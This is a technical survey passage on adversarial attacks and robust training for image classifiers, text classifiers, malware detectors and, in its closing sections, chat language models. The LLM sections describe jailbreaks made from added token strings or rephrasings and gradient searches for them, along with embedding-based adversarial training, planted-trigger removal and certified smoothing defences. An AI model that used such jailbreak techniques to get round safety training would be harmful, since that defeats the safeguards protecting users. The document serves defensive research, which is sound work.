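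Their attack, ℓ1-APGD, uses the exact projection. It starts by changing many values at once, then changes fewer as the best perturbation becomes sparser. For the first 60% of its steps, it searches balls larger than the limit, first three times as large and then twice as large, to find a good starting point for the search within the limit.

The table shows the accuracy of the same CIFAR-10 networks under each attack at an ℓ1 limit of 12. EAD is an ℓ1 version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, and B&B starts from an image in another class. ℓ1-AutoAttack combines several attacks and uses far more computation than the others.

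| Trained for | EAD | SLIDE | B&B | ℓ1-APGD | Square Attack | ℓ1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, using ℓ1-APGD | 64.6% | 66.6% | 62.4% | 61.3% | 71.8% | 60.3% |
| ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ | 51.6% | 53.2% | 50.7% | 49.7% | 63.5% | 46.5% |
| ℓ2 | 40.3% | 35.1% | 36.8% | 30.2% | 52.7% | 26.9% |
| ℓ∞ | 14.5% | 14.2% | 12.2% | 8.0% | 28.0% | 4.9% |
| ℓ∞, k-winners-take-all | 44.9% | 33.3% | 72.6% | 41.4% | 20.2% | 16.9% |

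ℓ1-APGD left less accuracy than SLIDE on 11 of the 12 networks that Croce and Hein tested, by 1.4 to 11.7 points. The networks were the same, so the difference is a weakness of the older attack, and a better search repaired it. The exception was k-winners-take-all, which masks its gradients, and there random search did best.

The weakness does more damage when SLIDE is used for training. Croce and Hein trained a network on ten-step SLIDE, and at first it was robust to both SLIDE and ℓ1-APGD. After about 4,000 training steps, it still resisted SLIDE, but its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell close to 0%, so the training had left the network vulnerable. This is catastrophic overfitting with a multi-step attack, which ten-step ℓ∞ training has not shown at the usual limits.

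Croce and Hein suspect that SLIDE's perturbations are all about equally sparse, so training on them leaves out much of the threat set. Changing 5% of the values at each step prevented the collapse, but robust accuracy ended at only about 50%. Tramèr and Boneh had run into the same problem and, for each attack, picked a random share of values to change, from 0.5% to 20%. Training on ten-step ℓ1-APGD worked best. The resulting network had 59.7% accuracy under five older attacks combined, slightly less than its 60.3% under ℓ1-AutoAttack. The gap may reflect mild overfitting to the training attack.

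### Choosing which pixels to change

Under an ℓ0 limit, the attacker may change a fixed number of pixels to any colour. There are about 5 × 10⁴¹ ways to choose 20 pixels from the 1,024 in a CIFAR-10 image, not counting the choice of colours. The threat set also has gaps, because a point halfway between two allowed 20-pixel changes usually alters 40 pixels, which exceeds the limit. A search therefore can't move smoothly from one choice of pixels to another.

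The simplest adaptation of PGD, from *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019), takes an ordinary gradient step and then projects the result onto the set of sparse changes. This method, PGD₀, tends to get stuck on its early choice of pixels. Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, separate the choice of pixels from their colours. Their attack, sPGD, works as follows:

1. Give every pixel a score, and change the 20 pixels with the highest scores.
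2. Adjust the colours with ordinary ℓ∞ PGD steps, limited only by the valid pixel range.
3. Adjust the scores by following their approximate gradient.
4. If the chosen pixels stay the same for three steps and the attack has not succeeded, draw new scores at random.

They compared it with Sparse-RS, a random search that swaps which pixels it changes, gives the new ones extreme colours and keeps a swap only if it helps the attack. Their ensemble, sparse-AutoAttack, combines Sparse-RS with two versions of sPGD. The table shows CIFAR-10 accuracy with 20 changed pixels. For sPGD, it shows the result for the more damaging version.

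| Trained on | Unaltered | PGD₀ | sPGD | Sparse-RS | Sparse-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attacks | 87.4% | 25.2% | 9.0% | 6.1% | 5.3% |
| ℓ1-APGD | 80.7% | 39.8% | 17.9% | 25.0% | 16.9% |
| PGD₀ | 77.5% | 56.0% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 2.4% |
| sPGD | 84.5% | 78.0% | 75.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |
| sPGD, with the TRADES loss | 89.8% | 86.1% | 81.7% | 61.8% | 61.7% |

Both the attack and the training failed here. The network trained on PGD₀ kept 56% accuracy under its own training attack and almost none under the ensemble. The network trained on sPGD with the ordinary loss was 39 points less accurate under the ensemble than under sPGD. Against the ℓ∞-trained network, sPGD came within four points of the ensemble, so it is not always a weak attack. It became weak against networks trained on it, as one would expect from gradient masking.

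Training on sPGD still raised accuracy under the ensemble to 36.2%, compared with 2.4% for training on PGD₀, and adding the TRADES loss raised it to 61.7%. A stronger training attack might help further, but Sparse-RS often needs thousands of queries per image, which is too slow to run throughout training.

*Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) measured why gradients mislead in this setting. Under ℓ∞, PGD can take a short step and recompute the gradient, but switching a pixel on is a jump. Let m be the correct class's lead, g its gradient at one pixel, v the change to that pixel, and λ a limit on how fast the gradient varies there. For an image with C colour channels,

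$$|\Delta m - g\cdot v| \le \frac{\lambda C}{2}$$

If the right-hand side is larger than the predicted gain, the gradient doesn't guarantee that the change helps. On nine robust CIFAR-10 networks, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of adding a pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. On the two sPGD-trained networks, it was −0.29 and −0.13.

sPGD moves to each new point whether or not it is better. The paper illustrates the cost with an example in which 50 of 1,024 pixels help the attacker, who may change 20 and needs ten of the helpful ones. If the gradient carries no information, a search that accepts every step succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. One that makes random swaps and keeps only improvements needs about 300.

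The paper's own attack, GRS, uses the gradient to choose which pixels to try swapping and what colours to give them, and keeps a swap only if it shrinks the correct class's lead. On 2,000 test images, the network trained against sPGD with the TRADES loss had 58.0% accuracy under GRS, 61.4% under Sparse-RS and 80.5% under sPGD. When GRS accepted every swap, accuracy rose to 87.2%. The network had trained against changes of up to 120 pixels, so these 20-pixel changes were well within the set that training was meant to cover.

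GRS partly follows gradients, so in this threat set one gradient-based attack finds far more errors than another that resembles PGD. But most of the improvement comes from testing each swap. An earlier version of GRS also left 58.0%, and it left 61.8% without any use of gradients. Sparse-AutoAttack misses some errors that GRS finds. Together, the two attacks left 56.3% on this network and 31.9% on the one trained with the ordinary loss.

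Training with fewer attack steps can eliminate measured robustness to sparse attacks. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) cut sPGD from 20 steps to one during training, and accuracy under sparse-AutoAttack fell from 36.2% to 0.0%. With the TRADES loss, it fell from 61.7% to 31.0%.

After such a collapse in ℓ∞ training, the network misclassifies images altered by smaller versions of the training perturbation. Zhong and colleagues looked for these errors in three collapsed networks by scaling down the one-step perturbations. Accuracy was at most 8.4 points lower than on unaltered images, while sparse-AutoAttack reduced it to 0% on all three. The one-step attack had changed the wrong pixels, and no adjustment of their colours would have exposed the errors. GradAlign and similar repairs therefore don't solve the problem. A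 small change in the network's weights can also move the worst perturbation to entirely different pixels, which makes the training loss more uneven than under the other norms. Zhong and colleagues smooth the loss with softer labels and a TRADES-like term, and report that this prevents the collapse and narrows the gap to multi-step training.

A patch attack combines a discrete choice of position with a continuous choice of colours. A 5 × 5 patch fits in 784 positions on a CIFAR-10 image, few enough to try one by one, but three patches have about 80 million combinations of positions. Zhong and Liu extend sPGD to patches by scoring positions instead of pixels.

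### Rotations and translations

An attacker who may only rotate and shift an image has three numbers to choose, an angle and two distances. In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (2017), Engstrom, Tran, Mądry and colleagues found that PGD did badly even at this small search. They allowed rotations of up to 30° and shifts of up to about 10% of the image's width, or 3 pixels on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

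The rotated and shifted image changes smoothly with the angle and the two shift distances, so an attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to all three. Engstrom and colleagues ran 200 steps of PGD on these three parameters from a random start. They compared this attack with the worst of ten random choices and with a search over a grid of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 combinations.

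| Network | Unaltered | PGD | Worst of 10 | Grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.31% | 79.84% | 73.32% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, ℓ∞-trained | 98.65% | 81.23% | 51.18% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.62% | 62.69% | 20.13% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞-trained | 80.21% | 33.24% | 19.38% | 6.02% |
| ImageNet, ordinary | 75.96% | 63.12% | 47.83% | 31.42% |
| ImageNet, trained on random rotations and shifts | 65.96% | 66.05% | 50.62% | 32.90% |

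On every network, trying ten random rotations and shifts lowered accuracy more than 200 PGD steps did. On the last network, PGD did not lower accuracy, while the grid search halved it. The attack alone explains these failures, because none of the networks had trained against PGD over rotations and shifts, and a grid search was enough to find the errors.

Engstrom and colleagues plotted the loss against the angle and the shift and found many low peaks. On MNIST, they also found large flat areas where the gradient gives no direction. On ImageNet, the angles that fool a network often come in separate bands with safe angles between them. With only three parameters, a search that reaches a low peak has few directions in which to escape. Mądry and colleagues saw maxima cluster under ℓ∞ limits, but that doesn't happen here.

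The small number of parameters also makes grid search possible. An error could lie between two grid points, so the search doesn't prove robustness, but *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) found that a finer grid of 7,500 transformations lowered accuracy only slightly. It also confirmed that grid search finds more errors than gradient search.

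A full grid is too slow for training, so Engstrom and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random transformations, which took about six times as long as ordinary training. Accuracy under the grid attack rose to 69.17% on CIFAR-10, compared with 58.90% for training on random transformations, and to 52.76% on ImageNet, compared with 32.90%. On CIFAR-10, the network was still 22 points less accurate under the attack than on unaltered images, but Engstrom and colleagues expect that a more reliable search during training would reduce this gap.

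### Robustness to a different threat set

The ℓ∞-trained networks in that table had never trained on rotations or shifts. Compared with ordinary training, ℓ∞ training helped slightly on CIFAR-10 but lowered accuracy under the grid on MNIST from 26.02% to 1.20%.

Some robustness carries over between norms. Under an ℓ1 limit of 12, the ℓ2-trained network kept 26.9% accuracy and the ℓ∞-trained one kept 4.9%. *Auto-ART* (2026) tested ten networks from RobustBench and found that accuracy under the worst of several norms was on average 23.5 points lower than under ℓ∞ alone. The networks were usually weakest under ℓ1. Robustness can also carry over in only one direction. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) compared 21 attacks on CIFAR-10, starting from an ℓ∞-trained network. Training against norm-limited attacks improved robustness to most semantic attacks,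 which alter properties such as hue, but training against most semantic attacks reduced robustness to norm-limited ones.

### Training on several threat sets at once

To make a network robust to several kinds of change, a developer can run an attack of each kind on every training image and train on the perturbation with the highest loss. Tramèr and Boneh tried this on MNIST with perturbation limits of 0.3 in ℓ∞, 10 in ℓ1 and 2 in ℓ2. "All attacks" includes label-only attacks. An image counts towards the last column only if it withstands every attack under all three norms.

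| Trained on | ℓ∞, all attacks | ℓ1, all attacks | ℓ2, PGD only | ℓ2, all attacks | All three norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 91.1% | 12.1% | 78.1% | 11.3% | 6.8% |
| ℓ1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 53.0% | 50.6% | 0.0% |
| ℓ2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 74.7% | 71.8% | 0.4% |
| All three | 71.7% | 62.6% | 75.7% | 56.0% | 52.4% |

Training on all three norms produced a network with 52.4% accuracy in the last column. If robustness to one norm did not reduce robustness to the others, a single network could reach 71.8%, the lowest of the three accuracies that specialised networks achieve. Part of the gap comes from gradient masking. The network kept 75.7% accuracy under ℓ2 PGD, which it had trained against, but other attacks within the same ℓ2 limit reduced this to 56.0%. It had learned brightness thresholds to resist ℓ∞ attacks, and these also prevented PGD from finding its ℓ2 errors. The training was at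 fault because it was supposed to cover the set containing those errors.

The ℓ2 columns also show that the PGD objective alone does not rule out gradient masking. The ℓ∞-trained network did better under ℓ2 PGD than the network trained on ℓ2 PGD, and Tramèr and Boneh report that it also had a lower loss under first-order ℓ2 attacks. ℓ2 training could therefore have reached a lower loss by learning the same thresholds, but the network would have lost almost all its real robustness. Training happened to reach a solution with a higher loss that was much more robust.

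The loss of accuracy was smaller on CIFAR-10. With limits of 4/255 in ℓ∞ and 2000/255 in ℓ1, networks trained against only one attack reached 71.0% and 66.2% accuracy against it, respectively. A network trained against both kept 61.1% under either attack, five points below the possible 66.2%. Training time grows with the number of threat sets because each needs its own attack.

Tramèr and Boneh prove that some conflict between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 robustness is unavoidable on certain data. In their example, one strong feature usually equals the label, +1 or −1, and many weak features are only slightly correlated with it. A small ℓ∞ change can reverse the correlation of all the weak features, and an ℓ1 change of 2 can flip the strong one. An ℓ∞ attack on a positive example and an ℓ1 attack on a negative one can produce inputs with identical distributions, so no classifier can average more than 50% accuracy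 under the two attacks. Real images are more complicated, and the theorem doesn't show how much of the measured loss in accuracy is unavoidable.

Recent methods have made modest progress. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image to a suitable combination of specialised networks. Under ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ attacks together, its accuracy was 18.23% on CIFAR-100 and 39.65% on ImageNet-100, a 100-class version of ImageNet. The better of two earlier methods reached 15.86% and 37.52%, respectively.

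Robustness to each of two sets also doesn't guarantee robustness to mixtures of them. Tramèr and Boneh let an attacker use part of the allowance for a rotation and shift, and the rest for ℓ∞ noise. For networks trained on both kinds of change, accuracy fell from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 83.8% to 62.6% on MNIST. These mixtures lie outside both sets used in training, so a developer who expects them has to include them in the threat set.

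## Discrete inputs: text, software and prompts to language models

PGD needs to be able to change an input in small steps, such as by making a pixel slightly brighter. Text, program files and prompts consist of separate symbols, so the threat set is a collection of isolated points with no valid inputs between them.

A language model turns each token (a word or a fragment of one) into a list of numbers called its embedding. An attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to these numbers, but a step along the gradient usually leads to a point that isn't any token's embedding. Rounding to the nearest token can undo the step. For example, if two synonyms lie at 0 and 1 on a line and the attack moves from 0 to 0.3, rounding returns it to the original word.

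A detector can look robust because the attacker rounds badly. Jafari and Shameli-Sendi (2025) measured this effect in *Evaluating the Robustness of Adversarial Defenses in Malware Detection Systems*, using detectors of malicious Android apps that describe each app by a list of zeros and ones. Carlini and Wagner's attack produces fractional changes to this list, which must then be rounded. Against an undefended detector, the attack succeeded 49.45% of the time with the better of two standard rounding rules and 100% of the time with a more careful rule. Against a defence called PAD-SMA, the more careful rule raised success from 8.25% to 36.82%. An attack designed for zeros and ones succeeded against PAD-SMA 94.56% of the time when it could change any number of features, although PAD-SMA had kept more than 83% accuracy under 15 earlier gradient attacks.

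### Swapping words or moving embeddings

Researchers have adapted gradient attacks to text in two main ways. A gradient-guided swap uses the gradient to predict the effect of each replacement. If the current word has embedding v_a and a candidate has v_b, the predicted loss is

$$L(b) \approx L(a) + (v_b - v_a)\cdot\nabla L(a)$$

The attack picks the replacement with the highest predicted loss, so it always produces real text. But the formula assumes the loss changes linearly between two words that may be far apart, so the prediction can be badly wrong, as it often is when a sparse attack switches on a pixel.

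The alternative is to run PGD on the embeddings and train on the perturbed embeddings without converting them back into words. The threat set is then usually a ball of radius ε around the original embedding. Gradient steps work normally, but the ball is a poor match for the set of texts an attacker could write.

Suppose a word's embedding is at (0, 0), two synonyms are at (3, 0) and (0, 1), and a word with the opposite meaning is at (−2, 0). A ball of radius 1.5 around the word leaves out the synonym at (3, 0). A ball of radius 3 contains both synonyms, but it also contains the opposite word, so training would push the network to treat the word and its opposite alike. Almost all the other points in either ball don't correspond to any word.

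Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call this mismatch the embedding gap. They embed whole sentences and find that only a tiny fraction of the points in a typical verified region correspond to valid sentences. Small balls are easier to verify but contain few unseen rewordings, while larger balls contain more but are harder to verify. They got better results by drawing a box around the embeddings of a sentence and several rewordings, then running PGD inside the box. The boxes depend on the quality of the rewordings. In one example, a language model rephrased a question about whether the other party is human as a question about enjoying conversation, so a network verified to treat both sentences alike would be wrong about one of them.

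A box also contains a lot of empty space. In the example, the smallest box around the word and its two synonyms has a corner at (3, 1), where there is no word. The convex hull of the three points is a triangle with half the box's area. With ten synonyms in ten dimensions, each along its own axis, the hull fills one part in 3.6 million of the box.

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, therefore trained on the hull. Their attack searches over weighted averages of the allowed words:

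$$\hat v = \sum_j w_j\, v(s_j), \qquad w_j \ge 0, \qquad \sum_j w_j = 1$$

Most such averages are still not words, so the researchers added a penalty that pushes the weight towards a single word. In one comparison, the penalty raised accuracy under a synonym attack from 61.6% to 75.7%.

The table shows accuracy on IMDB, a collection of film reviews that the network labels as positive or negative. Both attacks replace words with similar ones. The genetic attack evolves a population of altered reviews, while PWWS ranks words by their importance to the network's answer. An LSTM is a network that reads the words in order.

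| Training | LSTM, genetic | LSTM, PWWS | CNN, genetic | CNN, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.0% | 0.2% | 7.0% | 11.3% |
| Embedding ball | 20.1% | 11.7% | 36.7% | 46.2% |
| Gradient-guided swaps | 72.5% | 66.7% | 51.2% | 74.1% |
| IBP on boxes | 64.7% | 59.6% | 75.0% | 69.5% |
| Convex hull | 79.0% | 77.1% | 78.2% | 76.2% |

Training on the ball helped least in every column, probably because of the threat set rather than the search. Training on the hull also uses gradients, and it did best. But these figures are all upper bounds on true robust accuracy.

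### Word swaps with a proof or an exhaustive search

Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, obtained lower bounds on IMDB. They let the attacker replace every word in a review with one of up to eight similar words, which gives the median review 10³¹ possible versions and the largest 10²⁷¹. Treating all similar words as the same word would make the network robust but destroy the meaning, because chains of similar words link 19,122 words in their vocabulary, including "good" and "bad".

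One defense puts a box around the embeddings of each word's replacements and trains the network on these boxes with interval bound propagation (IBP). On 1,000 test reviews, a CNN trained this way kept 75.0% accuracy under the genetic attack, and IBP certified 74.2%. A CNN trained on random substitutions had 35.2% accuracy under the attack, and IBP certified only 0.3%. IBP training lowered accuracy on unaltered reviews from 89% to 81%.

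They also had the network learn to rearrange the embeddings so that similar words would fit into tighter boxes. Without this step, no CNN exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy. They did not try adversarial training, because running a search at every training step would have been too slow.

The 74.2% accuracy that Jia and colleagues certified can't settle the ranking in the table from Dong and colleagues. An IBP-trained CNN in that table has 69.5% accuracy under PWWS, which is below the certified figure, so the two results must involve different networks, reviews or allowed substitutions.

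For smaller threat sets, a computer can try every allowed text. Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) did this in *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* for two datasets, SST (sentences from film reviews) and AG News. In SST, the attacker could make up to three keyboard typos, which gave at most 1,436,026 texts per threat set, or up to three synonym swaps, which gave at most 5,136. In AG News, the attacker could make up to two typos, which gave at most 260,282. They used HotFlip, a gradient-guided swap attack, for adversarial training.

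| Threat set | Training | Unaltered | Under HotFlip | Exhaustive search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST, typos | Ordinary | 79.8% | 36.5% | 10.3% |
| | HotFlip | 79.0% | 74.9% | 25.8% |
| | IBP | 74.2% | 73.1% | 73.1% |
| SST, synonyms | Ordinary | 84.8% | 71.3% | 69.8% |
| | HotFlip | 85.0% | 76.8% | 74.6% |
| | IBP | 81.7% | 77.2% | 76.5% |
| AG News, typos | Ordinary | 89.5% | 75.4% | 65.1% |
| | HotFlip | 90.5% | 85.5% | 81.6% |
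| | IBP | 87.6% | 87.1% | 87.1% |

The last column is the true robust accuracy. For typos in SST, adversarial training raised it to only 25.8%, although it appeared to be almost as high as ordinary accuracy. Of the correctly classified sentences that some allowed set of typos could break, HotFlip missed 38% on the ordinary network and 92% on the network trained against it. By comparison, PGD missed only about one in eight vulnerable images on the PGD-trained MNIST network that Tjeng and colleagues solved exactly.

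Adversarial training still more than doubled true robust accuracy in that setting, but much of the apparent gain came from selecting a network that defeats the training attack. IBP training did far better, though it lost 5.6 points of accuracy on unaltered text. HotFlip is a fast heuristic, so a wider search during training might have narrowed the gap.

The gaps are much smaller for the other two threat sets, at 2.2 points for synonyms and 3.9 for typos in AG News. The size of the threat set may explain part of the difference, but AG News has large sets too, so the data and the network probably also matter.

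IBP worked in these experiments because the networks were shallow. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports that IBP gave no usable certificates for BERT, a much deeper language network, because the intervals grow exponentially with depth. The paper's own method certified 76.45% on IMDB.

### Software that still has to run

An attacker who alters malware has to keep it working. Most detectors first convert a program into numerical features, and *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) explains that an attacker can't always choose new features and then build a program that has them, because many feature lists match no working program and a valid edit often changes other features as a side effect. PGD on the features therefore searches a set that includes feature lists no working program could have, and it may leave out some that a working program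 could have.

*Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) compares the two kinds of attack on a Windows malware detector that developers update every month. The detector converts each file into an image. PGD changes the image's pixels within an ℓ∞ limit, while an attack called MalGuise edits the file itself without changing what the program does. The middle columns of the table show how often an attack made the detector miss malware it had previously caught.

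| Training | PGD, ε = 8/255 | Edited files | Unaltered malware detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD, ε = 2/255 | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| PGD, ε = 8/255 | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Edited files, recent malware only | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Edited files, old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

PGD training at 8/255 greatly reduced the success rate of PGD but had little effect on that of edited files, which fell from 12.9% to 10.2%. That drop is small compared with the variation between months, which had a standard deviation of about seven to nine points. Training on edited files helped against edited files but not against PGD.

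This failure came from choosing the wrong threat set, and it does not show that PGD searched its own set badly. PGD changes every pixel slightly, whereas editing a file changes a small part of the image, with no limit on how much each pixel can change. The undefended detector also already caught most of the edited files, which left little room for improvement. Li and colleagues attribute the detector's success to its architecture. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against a different detector.

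Training on impossible inputs can still help if they resemble the real attacks. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (2022), Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues trained networks to recognise traffic from botnets, which are groups of hijacked computers. Real traffic has to obey arithmetic rules, such as total bytes being equal to the number of connections times the bytes per connection. None of PGD's examples met all the rules the team checked, yet PGD training raised accuracy under a realistic attack from 0%, 84.85% and 70.84% on the three datasets to 100% on each.

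Both attacks had mainly changed the same feature in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine of 0.88 to 0.97 between their perturbations. In the study's malware test, the average cosine was only 0.39. Retraining on PGD examples in that test raised accuracy under attacks on working files from 76.25% to 76.83%, while retraining on altered files raised it to 95.24%. That test is weaker evidence about PGD training because the detector was a random forest (a collection of decision trees) and the PGD examples came from a separate neural network.

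Training on altered files may also protect against attackers that the developer did not anticipate. *REPLICANT* (2026) reports that training on a varied collection of altered malware made detectors more robust to an unseen attacker, but reduced initial detection.

### Training language models on perturbed embeddings

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal. Some jailbreaks add a string of tokens to the request, and others rephrase it. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁰ possible strings of 20 tokens. Gradient-guided searches can find strings that work, but a single search can take hundreds of thousands of model evaluations. R2D2, an early form of adversarial training for language models, ran such searches during training and therefore needed a great deal of compute.

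Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, moved the attack into the embeddings. Their method, CAT, takes ten gradient steps to find a small shift δ in the prompt's embeddings that makes a chosen harmful reply more likely. It then adjusts the model to lower

$$-\log f(\text{refusal} \mid x+\delta) \;+\; \log f(\text{harmful reply} \mid x+\delta) \;-\; \log f(\text{useful reply} \mid x_u)$$

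Here f is the probability the model assigns to a reply, x is a harmful request and x_u is an ordinary one. The last term keeps the model from refusing everything. A variant called CAPO uses no ordinary requests and instead penalises the model for drifting too far from its original behaviour. Training took 299 times less computation than R2D2 did.

They trained five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters and attacked them with real text, using one attack that adds tokens and two that produce more varied jailbreaks. Both training methods made the models much more robust, and in the best cases no attack succeeded. The min-max objective does not guarantee this result. A string of added tokens lies outside a small ball around the original prompt, so robustness within the ball does not imply robustness to the added tokens. The training also targets one particular harmful reply, and a model that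 resists giving it might still give another.

Xhonneux and colleagues also evaluated attacks on only 40 harmful requests, so an attack that fails on all of them could still have a true success rate of about 7%.

They report that the models trained with CAT and CAPO stayed useful. The model trained with R2D2 often refused harmless requests, but earlier tests missed this because they used the normal chat format when testing safety and not when testing usefulness. When both kinds of test used the chat format, the CAT and CAPO models refused far fewer harmless requests than the R2D2 model did.

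Later work supports the approach but finds it incomplete. *MixAT* (2025) reports that training on a mixture of perturbed embeddings and real text generalises better across attacks than training on either alone. The mixture produced much more robust models, and *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the mixture's running time as comparable to CAT's. This evidence comes from the developers of a competing method rather than from an independent test of the 2024 results.

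*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) gives a theory that helps explain why robustness carries over from embeddings to text. It analyses a simplified attention model whose prompt is a list of worked examples. The training attack perturbs the embeddings of these examples, and the later attack alters the last few examples themselves. Real language models are far more complicated than this model.

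Other researchers perturb the activations in a model's hidden layers, which is called latent adversarial training. Xhonneux and colleagues describe an early study by Casper and colleagues in which this sometimes made a text model more likely to forget triggers planted in its training data. Forgetting triggers is a different goal from resisting jailbreaks. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) treats hidden-layer training as a close relative of embedding training, but there is less evidence that hidden-layer training protects against jailbreaks.

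### Certificates for prompts

A certificate for a language model needs a precise threat set, and some recent work supplies one by limiting the number of changes to the prompt. Cheng, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment*, run a model on many randomly thinned copies of a prompt and combine the answers. A simplified version shows how such a proof works. Suppose each copy keeps 10 of the prompt's 100 words, and an attacker replaces r of the 100. The share of copies that contain none of the replaced words is

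$$\binom{100-r}{10}\Big/\binom{100}{10}$$

For r = 5, this is 58%, so the attacker can affect at most 42% of the copies. If 95% of the copies originally led to a refusal, at least 53% still do, which is a majority. For r = 6, the attacker can affect up to 48%, and the proof no longer guarantees a majority.

Cheng and colleagues report that their method cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2% and kept 94.1% of the model's usefulness on harmless requests. But the proof covers only a limited number of changes, and an attacker who rewrites the whole request exceeds any small limit.

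Other 2026 papers make related claims. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) presents a defence that also works with closed models, and *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) addresses multi-turn conversations. But no known certificate covers open-ended prompts the way an image certificate covers every change of at most ε per pixel. Nobody has formally described every way to make a harmful request, so there is no complete threat set for a proof to cover.
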